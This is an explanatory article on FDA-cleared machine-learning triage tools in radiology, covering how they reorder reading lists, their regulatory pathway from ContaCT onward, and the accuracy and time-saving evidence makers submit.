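# FDA-cleared machine-learning triage tools in radiology and the clinical evidence behind them

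## What does a radiology triage tool do?

A radiology triage tool is software that analyses a medical scan soon after it is taken and flags it if it shows signs of an urgent condition. A doctor still makes the diagnosis, and the flag affects only how soon the doctor looks at the scan. At busy hours, scans arrive faster than radiologists (the doctors who specialise in reading them) can read them, so a scan showing an urgent condition can wait behind a dozen harmless ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls these tools computer-aided triage and notification (CADt) software. It allowed the first one onto the market in February 2018.

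### One head CT, without and with the tool

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with a bad headache after a fall. A technologist takes a head CT (computed tomography, which uses X-rays to build up an image in slices). The scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive, and the scan joins the reading list, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the FDA, models ordinary practice as reading scans in order of arrival, except when a physician asks for a particular scan to be read immediately, which interrupts all other reading. Nobody has made such a request for this man. If nine scans are ahead of his and each takes six minutes, the radiologist opens his after 54 minutes, sees bleeding and phones the emergency department.

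With a triage tool, a copy of the scan also goes to a server that runs the software. A classifier, a program trained on many scans labelled as showing bleeding or not, computes a single score from the slices. If the score reaches a threshold the maker set in advance, the software raises a flag. Otherwise, the scan keeps its ordinary priority.

The flag can move a scan up the reading list, ahead of all the unflagged scans but behind any that a physician has asked for. In the example, the radiologist finishes the current scan and reaches the man's head CT in about six minutes, plus whatever time the software needs. The other scans that were ahead of his wait six minutes longer, because the software changes the reading order but adds no reading time. Thompson and colleagues assume that the radiologist interrupts the current scan as soon as a flag comes in, but they note that some radiologists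 may prefer to finish it first.

Other tools send an alert to a specialist's phone, including the first on the market, Viz.ai's ContaCT. According to Innolitics' *DEN170073*, a summary of the FDA's record, ContaCT uses a server to measure vessels in CT angiograms (scans taken after injecting a dye that makes the arteries visible), compares the measurements with fixed thresholds, and sends suspected blockages to a neurovascular specialist, who can view the images on a mobile device. The specialist may therefore see the scan before the radiologist has reported on it, but the radiologist still reads it.

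### Why an hour matters more for some findings

Most of the research on these tools concerns four findings, and they differ a great deal in what a delay costs.

A large vessel occlusion (LVO) is a stroke caused by a blocked large artery in the brain. Brain tissue beyond the blockage starts to die within minutes. Doctors can often pull the clot out through a catheter. The sooner they do, the more tissue they save, and an hour's delay may leave a patient unable to walk.

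Intracranial haemorrhage (ICH), bleeding inside the skull, varies more in urgency. Some bleeds grow over the first few hours, and a doctor who knows about one early can lower the blood pressure, reverse a blood-thinning drug or call a surgeon. Others are small and stable, and need only observation. On a chest X-ray, the urgent finding is often a pneumothorax, a lung that has partly or wholly collapsed because air has leaked into the space around it. A small leak often heals without treatment, but if pressure builds in that space, it can stop the circulation and kill quickly.

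Thompson and colleagues name LVO, ICH and pneumothorax as examples of time-critical disease. Suspected cancer on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is less time-critical. A tumour that shows on a screening mammogram has usually been growing for months or years, so another hour on a reading list makes no difference to it. The benefits of a quick reading are mostly practical, as the woman may have further images taken on the same visit and avoid some days of worry and a second trip.

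### Triage, detection, diagnosis and removal

A radiology triage tool gives one yes-or-no result for a whole scan before the radiologist begins reading it. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) sorts 104 products that the FDA authorised between January 2016 and October 2023 by what each one shows the clinician, and when. Unlike triage tools, detection software (CADe) marks suspicious places while the radiologist is reading the image. Diagnosis software (CADx) gives a score or a category, such as a suspicion of cancer from 1 to 10, and some products both mark and score.

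A triage tool may give only that result. The definition in the FDA's *Product Classification* database excludes any information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". A radiologist who opens a flagged head CT knows that the software flagged a possible bleed, but not where it is, and has to search all the slices for it. The same classifier could often support either a triage tool or a detection tool, and makers choose differently for different diseases. McNamara and colleagues found 14 products for intracranial hemorrhage, all triage tools, and 14 for breast cancer, which included triage, detection and diagnosis software.

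The federal regulation on triage tools, in the text published by FindLaw, states that such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". If the tool misses a bleed, the radiologist can still find it when the scan's turn comes. Software that takes normal scans off the list lacks this safeguard, because no radiologist reads the scans it classes as normal. McNamara and colleagues put products that interpret images without any clinician in a separate class, and found them in use for only one application.

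### How many tools there are

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices that companies may sell in the United States. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) uses a copy of the full list made on 15 October 2026, which the FDA had last updated on 4 September. The list had 1,614 entries, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives the same two totals.

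Each entry on the FDA's list is one authorisation, so a product authorised three times appears three times. Alshahrani merged repeats by name and maker and counted about 1,195 separate devices. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the list is not comprehensive, and staff compile it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications.

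Triage tools make up a small part of the list. The FDA files them under two product codes, which it uses to group similar devices. Alshahrani counted 86 entries (ContaCT and 85 later clearances) from 27 groups of manufacturers under the main code, QAS. The second code, QFM, covers many of the tools for mammograms and chest X-rays, and Innolitics' *QFM · Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions* lists 40 clearances under it. The two codes together have roughly 126 authorisations, or about 8% of the list if all of them are on it. The number of distinct products is lower. Aidoc, which has the most triage clearances, has 35 entries on the list under six product names.

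McNamara and colleagues found that triage tools made up 59% of the products in their sample, but they counted only software that helps to interpret images for signs of disease. A large share of the FDA's radiology entries are scanners with AI built in, or programs that process and measure images.

According to *AI in imaging*, a 2024 review, 69% of the devices under the main FDA product code analysed head CTs, and most of the rest checked chest CTs for clots in the lungs or tears in the aorta. Newer tools check for more conditions at once. Innolitics' *QAS · Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software* lists an Aidoc product, cleared in February 2026, that checks a CT for pneumothorax, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm and a broken or dislocated shoulder.

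### How to measure the accuracy of a flag

If a hospital runs a triage tool on 1,000 head CTs and 100 of them show bleeding, the prevalence (the share of analysed scans that have the finding) is 10%. The table gives illustrative results for the same classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Bleeds flagged | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Rightly unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
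| Low | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 95% | 80% | 35% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 27 | 873 | 80% | 97% | 75% |

Sensitivity is the share of scans with the finding that the tool flags, which at the middle threshold is 90 of the 100 bleeds. Specificity is the share of scans without the finding that it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900. A radiologist at work directly notices the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged scans that have the finding, rather than sensitivity or specificity. At the middle threshold, the tool flags 180 scans and 90 of them show bleeding, so the PPV is 50%, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

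The share of the list that gets a flag follows from the other quantities:

share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

With the middle threshold, the tool flags 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18 of scans, or 180 in 1,000. The first term is the true flags, the second is the false alarms, and the PPV is the first term divided by the sum. Prevalence appears in both terms, so the PPV can differ between hospitals even when sensitivity and specificity are the same.

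Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Going from the middle setting to the low one catches five more bleeds and adds 90 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A scan with a missed bleed gets no priority, and it also waits behind every false alarm that reaches the list before the radiologist reads it. A false alarm slightly delays other patients and takes up attention. Priority also helps less when many scans have it. At the low threshold, 275 of the 1,000 scans are flagged, so a flagged bleed may have to wait behind other flagged scans.

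The area under the curve (AUC) describes the classifier across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of normal scans that the tool wrongly flags as the threshold loosens. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen scan with bleeding gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* lists an AUC of 0.95 for cmTriage, a tool that flags mammograms, with a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 88.5%. Two tools with the same AUC can still miss very different numbers of bleeds, because a hospital runs each tool at a single threshold.

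### From an accurate flag to a better outcome

All these measures concern the flag. A patient benefits only if the flag leads someone to read the scan earlier, the earlier reading leads to earlier treatment, and the earlier treatment improves an outcome such as survival or disability.

Any of these steps can succeed while the next one fails. A tool may flag nearly every bleed but save no time in a hospital where radiologists already open emergency head CTs within minutes. A radiologist may spot a blocked artery half an hour sooner, but the patient may then spend that half hour waiting for an ambulance to a hospital that can remove the clot. Treatment may also start earlier but not change the outcome, if the first bleed has already done the damage.

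There is less evidence that triage tools save time than that they detect disease accurately, and less still that they improve patient outcomes. Thompson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most analyses of triage tools had dealt with diagnostic performance, and that the time saved for patients who have the disease remained unclear. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, meaning one that follows patients forward from its start, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had been tested on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The count includes devices such as scanners that use AI to reduce image noise, for which few people would expect a trial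 with deaths as the endpoint. It may also miss trials whose records do not name the device. The lack of outcome evidence is harder to excuse for triage tools, because the only reason to read one patient's scan before another's is to improve the first patient's outcome.

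## How does a triage tool get FDA clearance?

Most triage tools since ContaCT have reached the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Viz.ai had no earlier triage tool to compare ContaCT with, so it used the De Novo route instead. The FDA's decision on ContaCT still shapes how it reviews other triage tools.

### Device classes and the two routes

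US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, good manufacturing practice and truthful labelling. Class II devices also need special controls, which are testing and labelling requirements that the FDA sets for a specific type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, the strictest route.

A new type of device starts in class III, whatever its risk. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) explains that this happens automatically to any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976. A maker can avoid premarket approval in two ways:

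- In a 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device that does not itself need premarket approval.
- In a De Novo request, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate asks the FDA to place it in class I or II. If the FDA agrees, the device can then serve as a predicate for others.

Viz.ai filed its De Novo request on 29 September 2017. The FDA granted it on 13 February 2018 and put triage software in class II. The FDA announced in its news release that later triage software with the same intended use could go through the 510(k) process. The agency did not add the new device type to the federal code, as 21 CFR 892.2080, until January 2020. By then it had cleared tools for mammograms and chest X-rays under the same classification.

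### What "substantially equivalent" asserts

To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show with data that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker writes the comparison, usually as a table, and the FDA reviews it.

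Clearance is a judgement that the new tool is equivalent to its predicate, not that either has been shown to improve patients' health. When the FDA (2026) cleared an Aidoc tool in January, it wrote that the finding of equivalence does not mean that the device complies with other requirements of the law. It also pointed Aidoc to the rule on "misbranding by reference to premarket notification", which forbids makers to present a clearance as official approval. The trade press is less careful about the distinction. For example, Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026) reports a clearance but calls it an approval in the title.

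### The regulation, clause by clause

The regulation defines a triage tool as prescription software that helps prioritise images and notifies a designated list of clinicians that "time sensitive" images are ready for review. The FDA did not specify which conditions or how many minutes make an image time-sensitive, so makers of both mammography and stroke tools can use the phrase.

Triage software must not mark a location in the original image or otherwise direct the user to one. This restriction separates it from detection software, but some triage tools come close to doing what it prohibits. Aidoc's 2026 tool selects a representative slice for each suspected finding and can send it as a low-quality preview. The preview has no arrows or outlines, but it shows the radiologist roughly which level of the body to look at.

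The software also leaves every scan in the reading queue and runs alongside usual care, which the regulation calls "the default option for all cases". Most of the FDA's safety argument depends on this clause, because the usual process should still identify the patient if the software crashes or misses something.

The special controls require the maker to describe the algorithm and its limitations, fix the test protocol in advance, report a standalone test (of the software's output with no clinician using it) and supply documents such as a hazard analysis. The test set needs enough cases from important subgroups, such as different scanners or related diseases, to estimate performance in each. The label must cover the intended patients and users, the compatible scanners, the situations in which the tool may fail, and the test results with their statistical uncertainty.

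One control, specific to triage, requires the maker to provide results that "demonstrate that the device will provide effective triage", using an appropriate measure of clinical effectiveness. The FDA does not define effective triage, but gives the example of a shorter time until chosen clinicians review the prioritised images. This is only an example, so makers can propose other measures, and some have relied on accuracy.

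### The FDA's case for ContaCT

In its decision summary, which Innolitics' *DEN170073* reproduces, the FDA worked through the four possible results of the software.

| Result | What the FDA expected to follow |
|---|---|
| True positive: an alert for a real blockage | A neurovascular specialist joins the case sooner |
| False positive: an alert with no blockage | The specialist checks the images and disregards the alert, losing a little time |
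| False negative: no alert for a real blockage | The radiologist finds the blockage in the usual way |
| True negative: no alert and no blockage | Usual care continues |

On this account, only a true positive changes a patient's care, and the change is for the better. The FDA concluded that a miss adds no risk compared with standard care, and that the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks.

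To assess ContaCT's benefit, the FDA relied on Viz.ai's comparison of notification times and on published stroke research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives a patient 4.2 more days of healthy life on average. The evidence it described did not compare the recovery of patients treated with and without ContaCT. The FDA also noted that the regional health system still has to get the patient and the specialist to the operating room after the alert. Viz.ai did not run a reader study, in which doctors interpret scans with and without the software, because the device gives no diagnostic output beyond the alert.

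The same summary lists five risks, which the FDA called minor:

- The tool fails to prioritise a scan with a positive finding, and the patient's care is late or wrong.
- Flagged scans delay the review of other patients' scans.
- A hospital runs the tool on the wrong patients, or on images from incompatible scanners.
- The software fails and gives a late result, a wrong one or none.
- Clinicians use the flag to make or support a diagnosis.

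The FDA addressed each risk through the testing and labelling requirements in the special controls. A manufacturer can warn on the label against using a flag for diagnosis, but it cannot stop a doctor from doing so.

### Does the argument hold?

With ContaCT, a patient whose blockage the software misses should wait no longer than before, because the alert goes to a specialist's phone and the radiologist's reading list keeps its order. This assumes that people work as they did without the tool. If specialists come to expect an alert for every blockage, or radiologists feel less urgency about scans without an alert, the usual care that is supposed to catch a missed blockage gets slower. The FDA's first listed risk makes most sense in that situation.

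The argument is much weaker for tools that change the order of the reading list. Suppose a head CT with a bleed has five scans ahead of it, and each takes six minutes to read. A radiologist reading in order of arrival opens it after 30 minutes. If the software misses the bleed but flags two scans that arrived later, the wait grows to 42 minutes. The patient is then worse off than with no tool, even though the scan stayed in the queue.

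If all scans take equally long to read, moving flagged patients up the list delays other patients by the same total time. Reordering can still be worthwhile, because 12 minutes usually matter more to someone with a bleed than to someone with a normal scan. Whether it is depends on the tool's accuracy, the length of the list and the harm that delay causes. The FDA's claim that a miss carries no risk does not account for any of these.

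False alarms may also be more disruptive than the FDA assumed. It considered one alert at a time and judged the interruption small. ContaCT had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6% in its test. At those rates, if one scan in ten showed a blockage, it would send about 88 true alerts and 94 false ones per 1,000 scans. Each false alert may take only a minute or two, but the specialist may be treating someone else at the time.

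### From a stroke tool to a chest X-ray tool

Of the two product codes for triage tools, QAS covers "triage and notification software" and includes ContaCT, while QFM covers "prioritization software for lesions". The FDA's definition of QAS and the definition in RegDataLab's *QFM — Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions Class II* are identical except for the device name. The same regulation applies to both, and a maker can cite a predicate from the other code. Within two years, this made it possible to get from a stroke alert to a chest X-ray tool:

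| Tool | Date | Scan and finding | Predicate | Main evidence of effective triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT | February 2018 | CT angiogram, blocked brain artery | None | Notification times, compared with usual care |
| cmTriage | March 2019 | Mammogram, suspicious finding | ContaCT | Accuracy and processing time |
| HealthPNX | May 2019 | Chest X-ray, collapsed lung | cmTriage | Time to reading in a simulated workflow |
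| HealthCXR | November 2019 | Chest X-ray, fluid around the lung | HealthPNX | AUC above 0.95 |

cmTriage, made by CureMetrix, works quite differently from ContaCT. It sends no alert, and instead puts the word "Suspicious" in a column of the reading list, which the radiologist can sort by or ignore. In the summary that the FDA (2019) published with its clearance letter, CureMetrix acknowledged this difference and the change from head to breast. It also noted that both devices analyse radiological images of the human body, and marked them "same" on that point. It concluded that the differences were minor and raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness.

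One entry in CureMetrix's comparison wrongly lists radiologists as the users of both devices and marks them "same". According to the FDA's summary, ContaCT's mobile application is for neurovascular specialists, such as vascular neurologists. In describing ContaCT's intended use, CureMetrix also writes "radiologist" in several places where the original has "specialist" or "clinician". This hides the fact that ContaCT's alert brings in a second doctor, whereas CureMetrix's device reorders the first doctor's list.

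Zebra Medical Vision then used cmTriage as the predicate for HealthPNX, which flags a collapsed lung. Innolitics' *K190362* reproduces Zebra's comparison of the two tools, which differ in disease, body part and type of image. Zebra did test whether the tool changed the time to reading. Three radiologists read 588 stored X-rays in a simulated workflow, once in order of arrival and once with flagged cases first. The mean triage time fell from 69 minutes to 8. This result applies to one simulated list, and a hospital with a short list would save much less time.

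Zebra reported no such comparison for its next tool, HealthCXR. The summary published by the FDA (2019) bases effective triage on an AUC above 0.95, which does not measure waiting time, and adds only that the software processed a scan in less than half a minute.

These chains can reasonably be defended because the special controls apply to every tool. CureMetrix had to test its software on mammograms and Zebra on chest X-rays, and neither could rely on a stroke tool's accuracy. A De Novo request for each new body part would also take the FDA's time without necessarily producing better tests. But the FDA based ContaCT's benefit on research about strokes, in which minutes matter, and that research has no bearing on a screening mammogram. The argument that a miss does no harm also fits the later tools less well, because they change the reading order. Equivalence let their makers use the classification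 without making a new case on either point.

### From one finding to eleven

Some earlier triage tools covered several findings. The FDA's record of Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, for example, lists more than one kind of bleeding on a head CT. Newer tools for abdominal CT cover many more. In November 2025 the start-up a2z Radiology AI got clearance for a tool that flags seven conditions, including bowel obstruction and acute pancreatitis, according to AuntMinnie's *a2z Radiology AI nabs U.S. FDA clearance for CT device*. A tool for ten more findings followed in September 2026, as Hall (2026) reported in *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*. A third device, for nine findings, brought a2z's total to 26 that November, according to Imaging Technology News.

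Aidoc's January 2026 tool flags eleven findings, including appendicitis, kidney stones that block urine, spleen injuries and pelvic fractures. Its predicate is an Aidoc tool for a single finding, aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery that can kill within hours. In the summary attached to the FDA's letter, Aidoc argued that both tools have the same intended use, that each of the eleven findings is time-sensitive, and that it had adapted both algorithms from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model. In 2026 the FDA accepted the same predicate for another Aidoc tool whose four findings include a broken or dislocated shoulder, although a dislocated shoulder rarely threatens life.

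Aidoc also compared how long the devices took to send a notification. The new tool averaged 45 seconds and the predicate 10.7 seconds, which Aidoc called comparable. That is reasonable, since half a minute matters little on a long reading list. The summary's conclusion mistakenly describes both devices as flagging incidental pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung found by chance, which neither is cleared to do. The sentence may be left over from another submission.

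The accuracy figures raise a larger problem. Aidoc tested each finding on 280 scans, about half of which showed it, and reported specificities between 95.7% and 99.3%. Each is high taken alone, but a scan with none of the eleven conditions has eleven chances of a false flag. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − (0.985 × 0.957 × 0.978 × … × 0.964) ≈ 24%

If the errors tended to fall on the same scans, the figure would be lower, possibly as low as 4%. Everyday scans may also differ from the test scans. Aidoc reported results for each finding separately, and a predicate device that detects only one finding has no combined rate for comparison. The combined rate matters to a hospital because it determines how many scans go to the front of the list.

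A tool that checks for several conditions also gives more informative output. A single flag prompts the radiologist to look at a scan soon, whereas Aidoc's tool gives a separate flag and preview image for each suspected condition. A doctor who sees flags for appendicitis and an abscess nearly has a provisional diagnosis before opening the scan. The regulation still treats this output as notification, but the flags become more useful for diagnosis as the tool names more conditions, and diagnostic use is one of the risks the FDA listed in 2018.

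## What evidence do makers give the FDA?

Makers of triage tools usually give the FDA results from tests of the software's accuracy on stored scans and of how quickly it produces a flag. Neither test requires a doctor to use the tool on a patient.

### The usual study

Viz.ai's test of ContaCT followed a pattern that recurs, with variations, in later submissions:

1. The maker gathers a few hundred to a few thousand stored scans, typically from two to five hospitals or hospital networks. It often chooses them so that about half show the finding.
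2. It leaves out scans of poor quality or the wrong type.
3. Two radiologists judge each scan, and a third settles any disagreement. Their verdict counts as the right answer.
4. The maker runs the software on every scan, with the threshold already fixed.
5. It calculates sensitivity and specificity, each with a 95% confidence interval, and compares them with a goal that it set before the test.

Makers need far fewer scans if they choose them so that half show the finding. If one head CT in ten shows bleeding, a maker needs about 1,230 consecutive scans to collect 123 bleeds. Viz.ai tested its bleeding tool, Viz ICH, on 261 scans that included about that many bleeds. But the higher share of bleeds also raises the PPV, the proportion of flags that are correct. The PPV was about 89% in the Viz ICH test, but it would be 51% with the same sensitivity and specificity if one scan in ten showed bleeding.

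The exclusions matter too. According to the FDA's summary for ContaCT, which Innolitics reproduces, Viz.ai's criteria ruled out scans with metal in the brain, missing or misordered slices, slices thicker than 0.625 mm, an incomplete skull or no visible dye. The software also filters out unsuitable scans when a hospital uses it, so it is fair to test it without them. But a patient whose scan the software rejects gets no alert. Sensitivity across all patients with a blockage is therefore:

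sensitivity on accepted scans × share of those patients' scans that the software accepts

If ContaCT rejected one in ten scans with a blockage, its sensitivity would fall from 87.8% to 79%. The FDA's summary doesn't include the number of excluded scans.

A panel that sees only the images the software analyzes can show whether the software agrees with experts, but not whether both are right. If a bleed is too faint for the panel to notice and the software misses it too, the test counts the miss as a correct result. Some makers use a better standard. In its test of cmTriage, CureMetrix used biopsies to confirm the cancers and two years of follow-up to confirm that the other women had none. For a stroke tool that the FDA cleared in March 2026, the Australian company Harrison.ai gave its panel more advanced scans of the same patients.

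No doctor uses the tool in a study of this kind. Makers of software that marks or rates findings often submit more evidence, because a mark on the image can change the diagnosis. AZchest, which the FDA cleared in August 2026, outlines a collapsed lung and other findings on a chest X-ray. Its maker, AZmed, submitted a multi-reader study, in which several doctors interpret the same set of images. Such a study can show whether doctors trust the software too much or ignore it, but triage submissions usually include nothing comparable.

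### How firm is the 80% goal?

A 95% confidence interval accounts for chance in which scans the study included. If a maker repeated its study many times with new scans, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A small study gives a wide interval, so a goal for the lower limit is harder to meet than the same goal for the observed figure.

Viz.ai's goal for Viz ICH was 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. In the summary that Innolitics reproduces, the company counted the goal as met because the lower limits of the confidence intervals for both were above 80%. With about 123 bleeds in the test, the tool had to find roughly 88% of them for the lower limit on sensitivity to exceed 80%, and it found 93%.

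The FDA blacked out the performance goals for ContaCT in the public version of its decision, and the regulation sets no numerical goal. In the 2026 summary for its stroke tool, Harrison.ai calls 80% sensitivity and specificity the "typical, but not prescriptive" bar for triage devices. The tool flags acute infarcts (areas of brain that a stroke has recently killed) on a head CT without dye. Its sensitivity was 78.1% at one of the ten settings Harrison.ai reported. The predicate, Rapid NCCT Stroke, had much lower sensitivity, finding 63.5% of large vessel occlusions on the same type of scan, with a specificity of 95.1%. The FDA cleared both devices, so the 80% bar is evidently conventional rather than required.

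Makers of mammography tools have used other benchmarks. According to its summary, CureMetrix took its targets for cmTriage from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a US research network that records how well radiologists do at screening. The BCSC reported a range covering roughly the middle 80% of results, starting at 80.7% for sensitivity and 82.6% for specificity, and cmTriage's lower limits had to exceed these figures. For Saige-Q, a later mammography tool, Innolitics' overview lists an AUC above 0.95 as the requirement for effective triage under the product code QFM.

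None of these benchmarks is based on an estimate of how much a missed or delayed scan harms the patient. If 100 of 1,000 head CTs showed bleeding, a tool that just reached 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 80 of those 100, along with 180 scans without bleeding.

### ContaCT and its 44 timed cases

Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 CT angiograms from two US sites. The patients were all over 22 and had been assessed for stroke, and about half had a large vessel occlusion. ContaCT sent an alert if the dye extended less than 60 mm along the large arteries. Its sensitivity was 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2 to 92.5) and its specificity was 89.6% (83.7 to 93.9).

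Viz.ai also compared how long ContaCT and usual care took to notify a specialist. It had ContaCT's time for all 300 scans, but it took the usual-care times from radiology reports. Only 85 of the 300 reports noted when the radiologist told the specialist about an urgent finding. The comparison covers the 44 of those 85 patients who had a blockage that ContaCT detected.

The mean time to notification was 7.32 minutes with ContaCT and 58.72 minutes in usual care. The medians were 5.60 and 51.50 minutes. ContaCT's alert came before the radiologist's call in 42 of the 44 cases. Its timing ranged from 206.4 minutes before the call to 12.7 minutes after it.

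The FDA conceded that the difference "may involve some bias", because Viz.ai could analyse only the true positives with a recorded time. This could plausibly exaggerate the benefit. A radiologist has little reason to phone a specialist who is already looking at the images, so some of the fastest cases may have no recorded call. The comparison also leaves out the blockages that ContaCT missed, for which it saved no time.

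The FDA accepted the result anyway. It assumed that a difference of 51 minutes was large enough to outweigh the bias, and that the result would probably still be statistically significant if Viz.ai had times for every true positive. It also noted that the average for usual care in the medical literature was similar, at 66 minutes.

The FDA was probably right about significance, but a significant result shows only that the average saving is unlikely to be zero. The saving itself could be much smaller. ContaCT found about 130 blockages in the test. If it saved 51.4 minutes for the 44 timed patients and nothing for the other 86, the average saving would be:

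44 × 51.4 ÷ 130 ≈ 17 minutes

This assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Seventeen minutes would still be valuable in a stroke, but it is only a third of the published figure.

The two times also end with different events. The usual-care time ends when a radiologist has read the scan, found the blockage and told a specialist. The ContaCT time ends when the software sends an alert, which may be false and which the specialist may not see for some time. The FDA called the two measures "directly analogous". The time until a specialist first opened the images would have been a closer match, but Viz.ai couldn't record it because it ran the software on stored scans that no specialist was waiting for.

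### Three later submissions

The submissions for Viz ICH, Annalise Enterprise and cmTriage cover the three most studied types of scan. ContaCT is in the table for comparison.

| Tool and scan | Test scans | Sites | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Time measure | Published subgroup results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT, CT angiogram (2018) | 300, about half with a blockage | 2 | 87.8% (81.2–92.5) | 89.6% (83.7–93.9) | Alert after 7.32 min; specialist told after 58.72 min in usual care | None |
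| Viz ICH, head CT (2020) | 261, 47% with bleeding | 2 | 93% (87–97) | 90% (84–94) | Alert after 0.49 min; specialist told after 38.2 min in usual care | Site, age, sex, slice thickness, type and volume of bleed |
| Annalise Enterprise, chest X-ray (2025) | 3,252 in four groups | 4 | 95.0% (92.8–97.1) for pneumothorax | 94.1% (91.9–95.9) for pneumothorax | Flag after 42.3 seconds | None, but separate results for five findings |
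| cmTriage, mammogram (2019) | 1,255, of which 400 with cancer | "Multiple" | 86.9% (83.6–90.2) | 88.5% (86.4–90.7) | Result after 3.35 min | Breast density and type of lesion (AUC only) |

Viz ICH has the most informative subgroup results. The tool found 98% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 60% of subarachnoid haemorrhages, which are bleeds into the space around the brain, often from a burst aneurysm. The confidence interval for that 60% runs from 26% to 88%, which corresponds to six detections in about ten cases, so the tool's true sensitivity for these bleeds could be close to its overall sensitivity or far below it.

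Ten cases are too few to settle the matter, whatever the software does. Viz.ai used the Clopper-Pearson method for ContaCT, and the intervals for Viz ICH fit the same method. When a tool gets all of *n* cases right, this method gives a lower limit of:

0.025^(1/*n*)

A perfect score on ten cases would have missed the 80% goal, because the lower 95% confidence limit would be 69%. That limit exceeds 80% only with at least 17 cases, all correct. The special controls require enough cases in important subgroups, but Viz.ai applied its goal only to the whole set, in which the easier bleeds outnumbered the harder ones.

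Viz ICH also missed more of the smaller bleeds, finding 99% of those larger than 10 millilitres, 84% of those of 10 millilitres or less, and 73% of those of 1 millilitre or less. Missing small bleeds is less worrying if they are stable, but a small bleed may have only just started. The label excludes scans from any manufacturer other than General Electric, so a hospital with other scanners cannot properly rely on the test results.

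The 2025 version of Annalise Enterprise flags five findings on a chest X-ray: a pneumothorax, a tension pneumothorax (in which pressure builds up), fluid around the lung, free air in the abdomen and a collapsed vertebra. Its test was much larger than Viz.ai's, and the maker collected the X-rays consecutively, which left less room for choosing easy ones. The summary on the FDA's site gives results at up to five thresholds for each finding. For pneumothorax, sensitivity falls from 97.1% to 90.7% as specificity rises from 88.2% to 96.7%. The table above uses the middle threshold.

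All 3,252 X-rays came from test sets that the maker had already used in three earlier submissions. They were separate from the training images, so the software had not learned from them directly. But a company that knows how earlier versions did on a test set can favour changes that do well on it, even without meaning to. Each reuse therefore makes the results a slightly less reliable guide to how the software will do on new patients. The summary has no evidence that this inflated the results, and it includes no new test set that could be used to check.

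At least one of the five findings does not seem urgent. According to the label, flags for a collapsed vertebra are for staff of bone health and fracture prevention programmes, who arrange treatment for weak bones. This may be useful, but it has little to do with reading a scan within minutes. The summary also includes a claim that the chest X-ray tool effectively triages "non-contrast brain CT studies", presumably wording left over from another submission.

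cmTriage's summary shows how much depends on the threshold. The sensitivity of 86.9% and specificity of 88.5% belong to a setting that CureMetrix chose to match the median sensitivity of radiologists in the BCSC. The default setting is different, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 76.3%. That specificity is below the 82.6% that CureMetrix had to beat, so the tool as supplied would not have met the target that it reports meeting.

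CureMetrix estimates that cmTriage, at its default setting, would flag about 24% of women in a screening population where 0.5% have cancer. Among 10,000 women, it would flag about 2,400, including 46 or 47 of the 50 with cancer. A radiologist who read the flagged mammograms first would find nearly all the cancers in the first quarter of the list. But only about one in 52 flagged mammograms would show cancer, so "Suspicious" is a strong word for the flag.

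In the same summary, published by the FDA, CureMetrix writes that the software is more specific than radiologists at the same sensitivity. The comparison is weak because the two did not read the same mammograms. The radiologists' figures, from the BCSC, come from ordinary screening, in which some cancers don't show on the mammogram and are found months later. CureMetrix tested its software on biopsy-confirmed cancers. If doctors found most of those cancers through screening, the test set lacked many of the cancers that radiologists miss.

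### Processing time and time saved

The chest X-ray and mammography submissions measure how long the software takes to produce a result. This is a necessary check, since a flag that takes an hour is useless for an emergency. But the time that a patient saves depends on two other quantities:

time saved = usual wait − (processing time + time until someone acts on the flag)

Suppose the software takes 42 seconds and the radiologist opens a flagged X-ray five minutes later. The patient saves about 54 minutes if the usual wait is an hour, but only 18 seconds if it is six minutes. The maker's measurement is 42 seconds in both cases, so it doesn't show how much time the patient saves.

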